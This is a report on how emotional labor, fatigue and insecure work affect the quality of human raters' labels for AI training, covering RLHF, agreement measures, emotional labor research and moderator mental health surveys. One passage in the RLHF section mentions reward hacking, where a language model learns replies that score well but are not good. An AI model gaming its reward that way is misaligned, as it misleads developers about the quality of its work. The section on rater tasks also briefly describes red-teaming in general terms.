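# How emotional labor and wellbeing affect the quality of human raters' feedback

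## What human raters do and how the quality of their feedback is measured

Human raters, also called annotators, are people whom AI developers and their contractors pay to judge, compare, label or correct the material used to train and test AI systems. Their judgments influence which replies a chatbot learns to give and which messages a safety filter blocks, and developers also use them to check how well a finished model performs. Many raters work through outsourcing firms or online labor platforms and never deal with the developer that uses their labels. Critics worry that this work harms raters. Another concern is that tired, distressed or frightened people give worse feedback. A survey of raters' exhaustion can provide evidence for the first concern, but testing the second requires measuring both the raters' condition and the quality of their labels, so neither a survey nor an audit of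 labels is enough on its own.

This report considers four of raters' working conditions. Platforms often monitor raters closely. *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the London-based charity Privacy International, reports that workers in Venezuela and Colombia described strict timers that left no time for bathroom breaks. Some jobs require raters to show or hide particular emotions, such as by staying warm and patient through a long role-played conversation. Sociologists call this emotional labor. Other jobs involve disturbing material. In a 2024 open letter, 97 data labelers, content moderators and other AI workers in Nairobi described watching beheadings and child abuse, often for more than eight hours a day. Contracts are often precarious, with no guaranteed hours or pay, and Privacy International cites a Kenyan rater who habitually woke every few hours at night to look for new tasks.

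### The main tasks

In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) divide labeling tasks into two kinds. Some tend to be objective, such as finding the objects in a photograph. Others ask for a subjective judgment, such as which of two replies is better or whether a post is harmful. Much of the labeling for chatbots is subjective, which makes it hard to tell a careless answer from a sincere difference of opinion.

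In a preference comparison, a rater reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asked who the South African president was, and one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The rater preferred another model's reply, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. Developers like comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

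Rubric scoring asks the rater to grade an output against written criteria. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of feedback for tasks whose answers a computer cannot check. Even specialists using the same rubric can give very different scores. In 2026, Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. Experts worked through scenarios with the model, then used a rubric to score how much it had helped. Two of the chemistry experts judged it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0.

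Developers may also ask raters to write the reply that a model should have given, and then train the model to imitate it. Other raters label text and images by type of harm, such as hate speech or graphic violence. Developers use these labels to build classifiers, which are programs that screen what users type and what a model returns. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) gives Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as an example of a system that depends on human feedback.

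In red-teaming, or adversarial testing, the rater tries to get a model to produce a bad output. For example, the rater might disguise a request for instructions for a crime in a dozen ways and record which ones work. The rater has to invent the harmful requests as well as read the model's responses.

### How comparisons steer an AI system

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that can already answer questions and then runs as follows.

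1. The model produces two or more replies to each of many prompts, and raters mark which reply they prefer.
2. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. Training adjusts the numbers until preferred replies tend to score higher than rejected ones.
3. The language model writes replies to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely.

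The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If reply A scores d points more than reply B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1.39 gives 80%. Adding five points to every score would not change the predictions, because the gaps would stay the same. Comparisons can therefore show that one reply is better than another, but not that either is good.

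In the third step, the reward model replaces the raters and scores replies that nobody has read, so a habit in the raters' labels can spread well beyond the items where it began. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, with updates up to September 2026) lists several such habits, including a preference for long answers and for flattery. The language model can also learn to produce replies that score well but aren't good, which is called reward hacking. Developers therefore usually add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. The penalty does not correct the labels, but Liu and colleagues explain that it helps stabilize training when the reward model is noisy or wrong.

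Some newer methods skip the reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The raters' task stays the same, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats almost all of its analysis of human preference data as applying to these methods too.

### Where developers still use people

AI-generated data has replaced some human feedback, but unevenly. Lambert reports that strong models now write better training answers than most people can produce at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. In academic studies, AI-generated preference comparisons give results comparable to human ones, yet the leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. AI models can score tests cheaply, but people still have to create the tests and the reference answers.

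Developers' documents from 2026 fit that account. Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and that its contracts with the platforms include wellness standards for the workers. OpenAI writes in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it and its vendors create training data, some of it with experienced professionals, but gives no number of people. It also names human trainers as a source of data in its system card for GPT-5.6. Google (2026) lists "human-preference data" in a training summary for Gemini, and Google DeepMind uses the same phrase in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. The phrase could also cover choices by ordinary users, so it is weaker evidence of paid rating than Anthropic's statement.

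### Accuracy and gold questions

Accuracy is the share of a rater's labels that match a reference answer. A rater who gets 45 of 50 right has an accuracy of 90%. Experts often provide the reference answers by labeling a small part of the material. Managers can then mix these items, called gold questions, into the ordinary work, where they look like any other task. They can also require newcomers to pass a set of gold questions before starting, as Eckman and colleagues recommend.

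That 90% applies to the rest of the work only if the gold questions resemble that work. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Interviewees who used gold labels stressed that an unrepresentative set will keep missing the same problems. If the set contains only clear cases, a tired rater could score well on it while their judgment on borderline cases slipped. Many preference comparisons have no reference answer, so one rater can prefer a blunt reply and another a gentle one without either making a mistake.

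### Agreement between raters

When no reference answer exists, most projects instead measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give the same label. The raw percentage can mislead because two people who label at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two raters, corrects for this.

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
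| Rater A: harmful | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Rater A: harmless | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 60 = 80 replies, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater calls 30% of the replies harmful. If they did so independently of each other, both would say "harmful" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of replies and both would say "harmless" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

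κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between raters, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two raters each flag 10 of 100 replies as harmful but never flag the same one, they still agree that 80 replies are harmless. Chance agreement would be 82%, so kappa is about −0.11. In safety work, harmful items are often rare, so a high percentage of raw agreement can hide the fact that raters never agree on which items are harmful.

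Kappa has limits. Harvey and colleagues cite an earlier count of 22 published agreement measures, many of them mathematically equivalent, and find no clear threshold for a good score. More seriously, raters can agree because they have all misread the instructions in the same way. A drop in kappa over a long project may indicate fatigue, but a run of harder items would also lower it. Outsiders often cannot check rater agreement in published work. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, a review of major RLHF papers found no agreement statistics in most of their methodology sections.

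### Consistency with one's own earlier labels

A rater's consistency is how often they give the same label when they see the same item again. It seems to be the best of the usual measures for studying fatigue, because it compares each rater with themselves and so leaves out differences of taste between people. Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported it.

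They then ran a small test of their own. Online workers labeled 50 items from each of four datasets, on tasks that ranged from spotting offensive language to deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Two weeks later, the workers labeled the same items again under the same instructions. The 16 of 30 workers who completed everything matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and one another's 66.7% of the time. The researchers had picked items on which earlier raters disagreed, so both figures would probably be higher for ordinary material.

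If a rater labels the same item differently the second time, the new label isn't necessarily worse. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues observed that a person's understanding of a concept develops as they label. Lambert lists how repetitive labeling affects raters' own preferences as an open question. Consistent labels can also be wrong, because a rater may misread the same rule both times.

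### Honesty

An honest label reports the rater's own judgment under the instructions, whether or not it matches the expected answer. Suppose that, for the question about South Africa's president, a project asks for the factually correct reply, and its reference answer is the one naming Ramaphosa. A rater who sincerely believes that Zuma is still in office and picks the reply naming him has given an honest label, though a wrong one. A second rater believes the same thing but has noticed that checkers tend to favor the longer and more cautious reply, which here names Ramaphosa, and picks it to be safe. The second rater's label is dishonest even though it matches the reference answer.

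A gold question would penalize the first rater and reward the second. Measures of agreement and consistency have the same problem, since raters who all guess what the checker wants will agree with one another and repeat their own labels reliably. A label is honest if it matches the rater's private opinion, which the label alone does not reveal. Evidence of honesty has to come from elsewhere, such as interviews or studies of what raters gain by guessing the expected label. Instructions make honesty even harder to judge. Lambert asks whether professional raters who are told to apply a set of preferences do so or follow their own values. A rater who faithfully applies a rule they dislike is still giving an honest label, because the rule is part of the question.

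### Why the type of error matters

Bad labels have many causes besides the state of the rater. Harvey and colleagues separate five:

- error, when the rater does not follow the instructions
- ambiguity, when the instructions do not settle the answer
- impossibility, when the item itself does not contain enough information
- subjectivity, when the answer depends on personal values or beliefs
- identity, when the wrong kind of rater does the work, as when an AI system answers a question meant to elicit human preferences

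Fatigue belongs under error, and four of the ten interviewees brought it up. Rest would not help with the other causes. Privacy International, for example, describes raters who received conflicting instructions on whether a shirt's reflection in a mirror counts as a shirt. The layout of a task can also change the results. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which the share of offensive-language labels ranged from 52% to 59% across five designs of the same labeling task. Researchers have to rule out such causes before they blame working conditions for poor labels. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who overlooked them, treating widespread disagreement as raters' error and refusing to pay many of the raters, when unclear tasks were the more likely cause.

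Large projects commonly collect about three labels per item, and many keep the majority answer. How well this works depends on whether the raters' mistakes are independent. If three raters each give a yes-or-no label and each is independently wrong with probability e, the majority is wrong when at least two of them err, which has probability 3e² − 2e³. The majority is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time when each rater's error rate is 10%, and 15.6% of the time when it is 25%. The individual error rate rises two and a half times between these cases, while the majority's rises more than five times, so a modest decline in each rater's attention can remove much of the benefit of voting.

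Majority voting doesn't protect against a mistake that all three raters share. If an unclear rule leads every rater to the same wrong label on 10% of items, the majority is wrong on that 10%. If the raters also make independent errors at a rate of 10% on the remaining items, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of those, and its total error is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.028, or about 12.5%. The shared mistake accounts for 10 of those 12.5 percentage points, even though the raters agree perfectly on the items it affects.

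Random errors can distort preference comparisons. Suppose that a share p of raters truly prefer reply A, and that each recorded choice flips at random with probability f. The observed share for A is then p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f, or f + (1 − 2f)p. With a flip rate of 20%, a true preference of 80% appears as 68%. A rater can reach that flip rate without malice by clicking blindly on 40% of comparisons, because half of the blind clicks land on the reply they would have chosen anyway.

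In the Bradley-Terry formula, the drop from 80% to 68% shrinks the score gap between the replies from 1.39 to about 0.75. The better reply still scores higher, as it will for any flip rate below 50%, but the developer needs roughly three to four times as many comparisons to establish this with the same confidence. Some researchers try to correct for unreliable raters by multiplying the score gap by a reliability number for each person, where zero means pure guesswork. Liu and colleagues object that a single number can be too crude, since the same rater may be much less reliable on some kinds of prompt than on others. A single number would also fail to describe a rater whose attention fades over a shift.

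Errors that lean in one direction do more damage than random ones. Suppose that 60% of raters would prefer the shorter of two replies if they read carefully, but that they are exhausted and stop reading on one comparison in five. If they click at random on those, raters still choose the shorter reply 58% of the time. If they pick the longer reply on those because it looks more thorough, the shorter one is chosen only 48% of the time, and the reward model learns to score the longer reply higher. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

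## Emotional labor research and its predictions for rating work

The theory of emotional labor comes from research on flight attendants, nurses, bill collectors and call-center staff. Researchers have used it to argue that managing one's feelings for pay exhausts people and, less often, that it makes them worse at the rest of the job. Both claims matter for raters, because someone busy sounding friendly may score a chatbot's answers less carefully. Many studies examine exhaustion, but far fewer count mistakes, and most of the people studied worked with customers, patients or pupils.

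### Hochschild's account and Grandey's model

The sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labor" in *The Managed Heart* (1983), which drew on her research among flight attendants. She defined it as managing one's feelings to present a face and body language that others can see. She compared service work to a theater performance for the customer, which an employee spoils by losing their temper. Employers set display rules, which are expectations about the emotions workers should show or hide. Workers may learn these rules from training materials or by watching colleagues. Some rules call for cheerfulness, but bill collectors may have to seem angry, and judges and therapists often have to show no reaction.

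Hochschild described two ways to follow a display rule. In surface acting, workers change only what others can see, for example by smiling at a customer they dislike. In deep acting, they try to change the feeling itself. The flight attendants she studied had learned to think of difficult passengers as children so that they would not get angry at childish behavior. Hochschild expected harm both from the effort of keeping up a smile and from the employer's control over something as personal as a feeling.

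Other scholars disagreed about how tiring this is and even about what to call emotional labor. Ashforth and Humphrey argued in 1993 that acting can become routine and effortless, and they defined emotional labor by the behavior that customers observe. Morris and Feldman (1996) put more weight on the job, including how often workers deal with people and how many different emotions they have to show. The psychologist Alicia Grandey combined these views in *Emotion Regulation in the Workplace* (2000). Her model treats the features of the job as causes and the visible display as the goal. Emotional labor is the process in between:

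1. Something happens at work, such as an insult from a customer. The worker's heart rate rises and the body releases stress hormones.
2. The worker feels an urge to shout, cry or complain, which the display rule forbids.
3. The worker deep acts, either by thinking about something pleasant or by seeing the event in a different light, or surface acts by hiding, faking or exaggerating an expression.
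4. Over time, this affects burnout, job satisfaction, performance and withdrawal from the job. Autonomy and support from supervisors and colleagues can change how strong these effects are.

One of Grandey's examples of deep acting is an aspiring opera singer who whistled arias while serving coffee, because doing something she loved helped her feel cheerful. Some workers don't need deep acting because they already feel the emotion their job requires. Researchers call this felt emotion, or emotional consonance, and it should take little or no effort.

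Grandey argues that surface acting is harmful because it hides an emotion without ending it. She cites two laboratory studies in which participants hid their sadness or disgust. Observers saw less emotion, but the participants felt as much as before and stayed just as physically aroused. Deep acting had mixed results in one of these studies. People who tried to see a disgusting video differently reported and showed less disgust, but their physical signs of emotion were no lower than those of people who had not tried. Grandey also warns that no one in these studies had to hide one emotion while displaying another, which many service jobs require.

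### Emotional labor, distress, tiredness and burnout

Surveys often measure emotional labor together with other strains. *High Emotional Demands at Work and Poor Mental Health in Client-Facing Workers* reports that the European Working Conditions Survey defines emotional demands as hiding one's feelings, handling angry clients, and being in emotionally disturbing situations. Only hiding one's feelings is emotional labor in Grandey's sense. A moderator who watches violent videos alone at home has nobody to hide feelings from, but could still report very high emotional demands.

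Tiredness and burnout can result from emotional labor, but they have many other causes, and a rater can burn out on a job that involves no acting. Tiredness follows any long effort and usually passes with rest. Burnout lasts longer, so a rater who is tired after a ten-hour shift is not necessarily burned out. An, Yin and Wang (2026), in *The impact of emotional labor on turnover intention*, use the standard definition of burnout as emotional exhaustion, cynicism, and a reduced sense of accomplishment.

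One way to tell emotional labor apart from distress caused by content is to imagine the job without one of them. Take a content moderator, who decides whether posts break a platform's rules, and whose supervisors expect the team to stay calm during violent videos. The videos would still be distressing if the supervisors dropped that expectation. If the videos were harmless, the moderator would have little emotion to hide. The job involves both strains, so high rates of illness among moderators cannot show how much each contributes. The two may also make each other worse. *Managing Emotions at Work* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a review of 143 studies, mentions research on nurses in which secondary traumatic stress, meaning trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering, damaged their ability to regulate their emotions.

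A rater who reads two replies to a grieving user and marks the warmer one is not doing emotional labor, although the work may be sad or tedious. The task is about emotion, but the rater can frown, yawn or cry without breaking any rule. The case is less clear if the instructions ask the rater to imagine being the grieving user. That resembles deep acting, since the rater tries to call up a feeling, but its purpose is to reach a judgment and no one sees a display.

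A chat worker who plays a persona does emotional labor in almost every message. The Kenyan data worker Michael Geoffrey Asia has described this kind of companion chat work. Hochschild's definition mentions the face and body, which a text chat hides, but Grandey's covers any expression that a worker regulates for an employer, including affectionate words. A rater who has to stay patient while playing a user in a long conversation with a model is also doing emotional labor, even though there is no customer to please.

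However, persona work may not feel like surface acting all the time. In *Persona-mediated dissociation*, Sather (2026) proposes that sex workers' invented personas can protect them by distancing the private self from the client. Sather expects distress mainly when workers keep up the persona for long periods, find it hard to leave the role, or have no support or chance to unwind. The theory is untested and concerns a different occupation, but it is a reason to ask chat workers how easily they can stop being the character, as well as how often they fake a feeling.

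### Evidence on exhaustion, mental health and performance

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found a clear difference between surface and deep acting. *Moving emotional labor beyond surface and deep acting* (Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and Wax, 2012) combined 109 studies covering 36,619 participants. The table gives its average correlations, adjusted for imprecise measurement. A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect relationship, and 0 means no relationship.

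| Outcome | Surface acting | Deep acting |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Intention to quit | 0.23 | −0.09 |
| Withdrawal from work | 0.12 | −0.23 |
| Job performance | no correlation | 0.12 |

The correlation of 0.40 between surface acting and burnout is large for this kind of research, but many workers don't fit the pattern. If both measures follow a bell curve, workers in the upper half for surface acting have about a 63% chance of being in the upper half for burnout. For deep acting, the figure is about 51%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Felt emotion had almost no correlation with burnout (0.05) and was associated with higher job satisfaction (0.35), though the satisfaction result comes from only three studies.

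Display rules alone accounted for about 1% of the differences in burnout between workers, and surface acting accounted for another 15%. This suggests that an instruction to be warm does little lasting harm to workers who already feel warm, and that the harm starts when they have to fake it.

Hülsheger and Schewe (2011), in *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor*, reached similar conclusions from 95 studies. Surface acting and the gap between felt and required emotions correlated with poor wellbeing at 0.39 to 0.48. The two meta-analyses cover roughly the same period and probably share many studies, so they don't independently confirm each other. Humphrey (2023), in *Emotional labor and employee outcomes*, drew on 175 studies of burnout and job satisfaction and concluded that emotional labor can be harmful or beneficial.

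Burnout is not a mental illness, but a separate meta-analysis by Zhao, Gao and Gao (2025), *The impact of emotional labor on mental health*, covers mental health. Sather reports that it linked surface acting, and the gap between felt and displayed emotion, to depression, anxiety, insomnia and poorer mental health overall, but found no consistent relationship between deep acting and poor mental health. Sather does not report the size of these links.

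The evidence on performance is weaker and less consistent. Hülsheger and Schewe found small negative correlations for surface acting and the emotional gap, between −0.05 and −0.20, but Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues found none. In Hülsheger and Schewe's data, deep acting correlated at 0.37 with customer satisfaction and 0.18 with emotional performance (how well workers produce the required display). Neither outcome is very relevant to raters, who have no customers and whose work quality depends on accuracy. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues did examine performance on the job's other tasks and found a correlation of 0.20 with deep acting, but they had only three studies.

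Most of these numbers come from people who reported both their own acting and their own exhaustion, often in the same questionnaire. Someone who tends to see things negatively may report more of both. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between surface acting and a general tendency toward negative emotions, so personality may explain part of the link between surface acting and burnout.

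Of the 143 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 88 also surveyed people only once, so they cannot show whether acting causes exhaustion or exhausted people act more. The review's longer studies support both directions. In one study, teachers who did more deep acting were less exhausted a year later. In another, teachers who were more exhausted at the start did more emotional labor five months later. A worker who has run out of patience may have no option but to fake it. Sayre, Chi and Grandey (2025) describe a spiral in which surface acting and exhaustion each make the other worse. According to a summary in emlyon's *how to escape a surface acting spiral*, time to relax and recover can help people break out of it.

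It is also unclear how far these findings apply to raters. Zhang and colleagues included only studies of full-time employees in jobs with constant human contact, whereas many raters are freelancers who spend the day alone with a screen. An and colleagues mention a study of Korean office workers in which deep acting was associated with more burnout. The researchers who ran it thought this might be because the workers did not deal with customers. If they are right, advising raters to deep act could increase their burnout.

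### The call-center experiment

Experiments can avoid the timing problem by assigning comparable people different display rules. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues compared 16 survey results with 8 experimental results. Emotional labor was associated with slightly better performance in the surveys but slightly worse performance in the experiments.

*Display rules versus display autonomy* (Goldberg and Grandey, 2007) reports the experiment closest to rating work, a call-center simulation. Participants took three calls from simulated customers and filled in an order form. Some received positive display rules, which told them to be enthusiastic and hide any frustration. The others could express themselves as they liked. In one call, the customer was hostile. The researchers measured how exhausted participants felt afterwards and counted the errors on the form.

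Participants with display rules reported more exhaustion and made more errors. A hostile customer also left participants more exhausted overall and led to more errors during that call. Goldberg and Grandey had expected hostility and display rules to interact, but their data did not support this.

Surface acting explained why the display rules increased exhaustion, and deep acting did not, which fits the surveys. The display rules also had a direct effect on errors, meaning that the analysis did not trace the extra errors to surface acting.

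Filling in an order form while talking to a customer resembles scoring a chatbot's answers while playing a friendly user. The experiment is also unusual in measuring both the workers' condition and the accuracy of their records. But it does not show that exhaustion caused the errors. If the display rule caused the exhaustion and the errors separately, longer breaks might make raters feel better without making their labels more accurate, and dropping the rule might improve accuracy more.

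The experiment was a short simulation, so it measured tiredness rather than burnout. The researchers controlled the display rules, but participants chose how much to surface act, so the evidence that surface acting caused the exhaustion is weaker than the evidence that the rules did.

### Depletion and divided attention

Goldberg and Grandey based their study on resource-depletion theories, which hold that self-control uses up a limited supply of energy and attention. The best-known version is ego depletion. In one of the original experiments, published by Roy Baumeister and colleagues in 1998, people who hid their reactions to a film later solved fewer anagrams than people who reacted freely. If hiding a feeling has this effect, a chat worker who stays polite to a rude customer should do worse on the next task, even if that task involves no acting.

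Large replications have cast serious doubt on ego depletion. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues ran the same experiment in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero, about 0.04 standard deviations. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported an effect of about 0.06 across 36 laboratories and about 3,500 participants. Effects this small would make no practical difference to a rater's work.

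The replications don't rule out every form of fatigue. Hagger's team used a short task in which people looked for letters in words, which is very different from pretending to be in love with strangers for eight hours. Most emotional labor researchers also rely on broader theories. According to Zhang and colleagues, a common one is conservation of resources theory, in which people suffer strain when they lose things they value or fear losing them. The failed replications don't refute that theory, but it is hard to say what result would, because almost anything can count as a resource.

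Divided attention is a simpler explanation for the errors. Someone monitoring their tone of voice has less attention left for the order form. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues quote a researcher who mentions several studies in which people who suppressed their emotions remembered less social information, which suggests that suppression takes up mental capacity. Divided attention would explain why display rules affected errors directly, and why the hostile customer raised errors during that call in particular. If depletion were the cause, errors should also rise on later calls. The hostile call is only weak evidence for divided attention, though, because an insult can distract people even when they have no display rule to follow.

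Lower motivation could also play a part. Workers who resent having to sound enthusiastic may put less effort into the form. These explanations lead to different expectations for a rater who has to play a cheerful user:

| Explanation | While playing the role | After the role ends |
|---|---|---|
| Divided attention | More errors | Back to normal at once |
| Depletion | More errors as time passes | More errors until the rater has rested |
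| Lower motivation | More errors, unless accuracy is rewarded | More errors if the resentment lasts |

### Predictions for raters

*Emotions in annotation* (2023), a literature review from a workshop on data annotation, concludes that the nature of the material may be crucial to how annotators feel. It also lists their initial motivation, time pressure, repetitiveness, reactions to particular words or scenes, and demographic background as influences, but not display rules. The review proposes several hypotheses and an experiment to study them, but does not report results from that experiment. Combining its list with emotional labor research leads to different predictions for different tasks.

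The clearest prediction is for raters who perform and judge at the same time, such as those who play a user in a long conversation and score each reply. They should make more errors when they have to sound enthusiastic than when they can write as they please. To find out why, a developer could plant factual mistakes in a chatbot's replies and require half of the raters to sound enthusiastic. Some raters in each group would score the replies during the conversation, and the others would score them afterwards from a transcript. If the requirement causes errors by dividing raters' attention, it should do little harm to the transcript scores. If it leaves raters depleted, those scores should be less accurate too. Divided attention would be easy to remedy, since the developer could have raters score the replies after the conversation.

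Emotional labor theory does not apply to raters who compare replies in silence and follow no display rules. If their labels get worse over a shift, time pressure and repetition are more likely causes. The order of the items may still affect their labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Affective Priming on Emotional Annotations* describes how emotional material can change how annotators perceive the next item without their noticing. A mildly cold reply might get a different warmth score after ten cruel messages than after ten kind ones. Developers could check for this by showing the same items to different raters in different orders. If every rater sees the cruel messages first, they may all make the same mistake and still agree with one another.

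Deep acting could change labels in a way surface acting does not. A rater who fakes patience still has a private opinion to report, but one who works up real affection for a character may come to like the replies more. The label would be honest but would reflect a feeling the job produced. Moderation carries a similar risk. The people who tried to see the disgusting video differently reported less disgust, so a moderator who uses that technique all day might start to rate violent material as less severe. Someone could test this by giving the same clips to moderators with and without training in the technique. If the trained moderators gave lower severity ratings, it would mean that a technique that protects moderators also changes the data, and the developer would have to allow for it.

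Emotional labor theory gives less reason to expect dishonest labels. A chat worker whose job requires faking affection for customers may still score a model honestly. Raters who hide their true judgments probably do so because of how their employer checks or pays them, which emotional labor studies rarely examine.

Insecure work should make emotional labor harder. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which people did more surface acting and less deep acting on days when they felt less secure in their jobs. The researchers attributed this to ego depletion, but the pattern could be real even if that explanation is wrong. Persona workers should therefore fake more, and feel more exhausted, in weeks when they do not know whether there will be another task. Employer support may help, since in An and colleagues' survey of 265 employees at a Chinese bank, surface acting was less strongly linked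 to burnout among those who felt supported. Monitoring is a separate pressure and should be tested in separate experiments.

The burden of a display rule should also depend on who does the work. *Following Display Rules in Good or Bad Faith?* (Allen, Pugh and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 484 Australians who dealt with customers. People who enjoyed serving customers did more deep acting, and the link between display rules and surface acting depended on how much people enjoyed the work. The researchers had predicted a stronger link among those who cared less about serving customers. If the same holds for persona work, letting raters choose or refuse a character should reduce faking. It might also change the data, because people who volunteer to play a devoted companion may judge warmth differently from other people.

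Any test of these predictions needs far more raters to detect an effect on labels than an effect on wellbeing. Suppose the correlation between surface acting and exhaustion is 0.40, as in the meta-analysis of burnout, and the correlation between exhaustion and label errors is 0.30, which is only a guess. If surface acting affects labels only through exhaustion, its correlation with errors is 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. A study needs about 47 raters for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.40, but about 540 for a correlation of 0.12. With 50 raters, the chance of detecting the 0.12 correlation is only about 13%, so a small study could easily find that surface acting exhausts raters but miss a real effect on their labels.

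## Surveys and clinical interviews with content moderators

Content moderators, much like raters who label harmful material for a safety classifier, look at one disturbing item after another and put each into a category. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2024) defines this work, which it calls content review, as repeatedly classifying potentially harmful material without being able to intervene to help anyone. The definition includes people who check the safety of AI systems. Some workers have done both jobs. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Kenyan moderators at the outsourcing firm Sama who later labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for ChatGPT's safety screening.

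Content moderators are an imperfect comparison for raters. According to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025), moderators often have only 10 to 30 seconds to make a decision. A moderator who spends 15 seconds on each item would review 1,920 in an eight-hour shift without breaks, while a rater who spends five minutes on each preference comparison would finish 96. Moderators also see photographs and videos of real events, whereas a rater may be reading a story made up by a chatbot. None of the studies below compares text with images, so they cannot show whether reading is easier to bear.

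The jobs are also structured differently. Most of the moderators in these studies worked for a company, often in a team, while many raters are freelancers who pick up tasks from a platform. Freelancers may find it easier to skip a horrible task, but may have no colleagues to talk to about the ones they do. Rates of illness among moderators are therefore a poor estimate of the rates among raters. The studies are more useful as evidence about what makes such work harmful.

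### The questionnaires and their cutoffs

Most of the results come from short questionnaires about symptoms. Researchers add up the answers and compare the total with a cutoff.

| Questionnaire | What it measures | Range | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-10 | General distress in the past week | 0–40 | 11 or more is in the clinical range, 13 or more suggests depression, and 25 or more is severe |
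| SWEMWBS | Wellbeing in the past two weeks | 7–35 | 19.5 or less is low, and 27.5 or more is high |
| SVTS | Trauma symptoms and a darker view of other people | 17–85 | None |
| PDS-5 | PTSD symptoms in the past two weeks | 0–80 | 27.5 or more suggests PTSD |
| PHQ-9 | Depression in the past two weeks | 0–27 | 10 or more suggests major depression |
| SSS-8 | Physical symptoms, such as headaches, in the past week | 0–32 | 8 or more is at least moderate |
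| AUDIT-10 | Alcohol misuse | 0–40 | 8 or more suggests hazardous drinking |

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) involves unwanted memories of a trauma, avoidance of reminders, negative emotions and constant alertness. Since 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has accepted repeated exposure to the details of other people's trauma as a possible cause. Exposure through videos or pictures counts only if it is part of the person's job, so a content moderator's exposure can qualify.

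A score above a cutoff is a reason to see a clinician, not a diagnosis. Suppose a questionnaire catches 80% of people who have PTSD and wrongly flags 20% of people who don't. In a workforce of 100 where 5 people have PTSD, it would flag 23 workers, 19 of them wrongly. Cases can also be missed. Gonzalez and Matias point out that people may avoid a diagnosis because they fear stigma or trouble at work.

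One review covers 143 studies that tested questionnaires on secondary trauma, burnout and related problems, mostly in jobs such as nursing and social work. It describes 12 questionnaires in detail and finds that many fit moderators badly because they assume the worker has clients. One includes an item on feeling helpless to assist clients. Four of its eight items cover the nature of the job, including how distressing the material is, so a moderator with a heavy workload could get a higher trauma score without having more symptoms. This makes the scale unsuitable for testing whether exposure causes trauma.

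None of the 12 is in the table above. Spence and colleagues wrote the SVTS for their survey in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024), with items such as "I often feel sad" that apply to workers who have no clients. It correlated at 0.65 with the CORE-10 in that survey and at 0.77 in the replication, so it may largely measure general distress. The CORE-10 and PHQ-9 also apply to workers without clients, but researchers can't tell from them whether the job caused the symptoms.

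### An anonymous survey and its replication

Spence and colleagues recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 213 people who started it, 167 finished. Most lived in Europe, and they had done the job for more than four years on average. More than half (53%) scored in the clinical range on the CORE-10, a measure of psychological distress, and 47.6% scored 13 or more. Over a quarter had low wellbeing, compared with about 15% of the general population.

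Nobody knows who chose not to answer the survey, and moderators whom the job had hurt may have been more willing to take part. The researchers also could not confirm that everyone who answered was a moderator. Spence and DeMarco therefore repeated the survey inside one international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry, where 160 of roughly 200 moderators responded. They were younger than the earlier respondents, mostly men and mostly in Asia. A smaller share scored 13 or more on the CORE-10 (33.75%), but low wellbeing was about as common as before (28.8%). The high response rate makes it less likely that only unhappy moderators answered, but the survey still missed moderators who had already quit because of distress.

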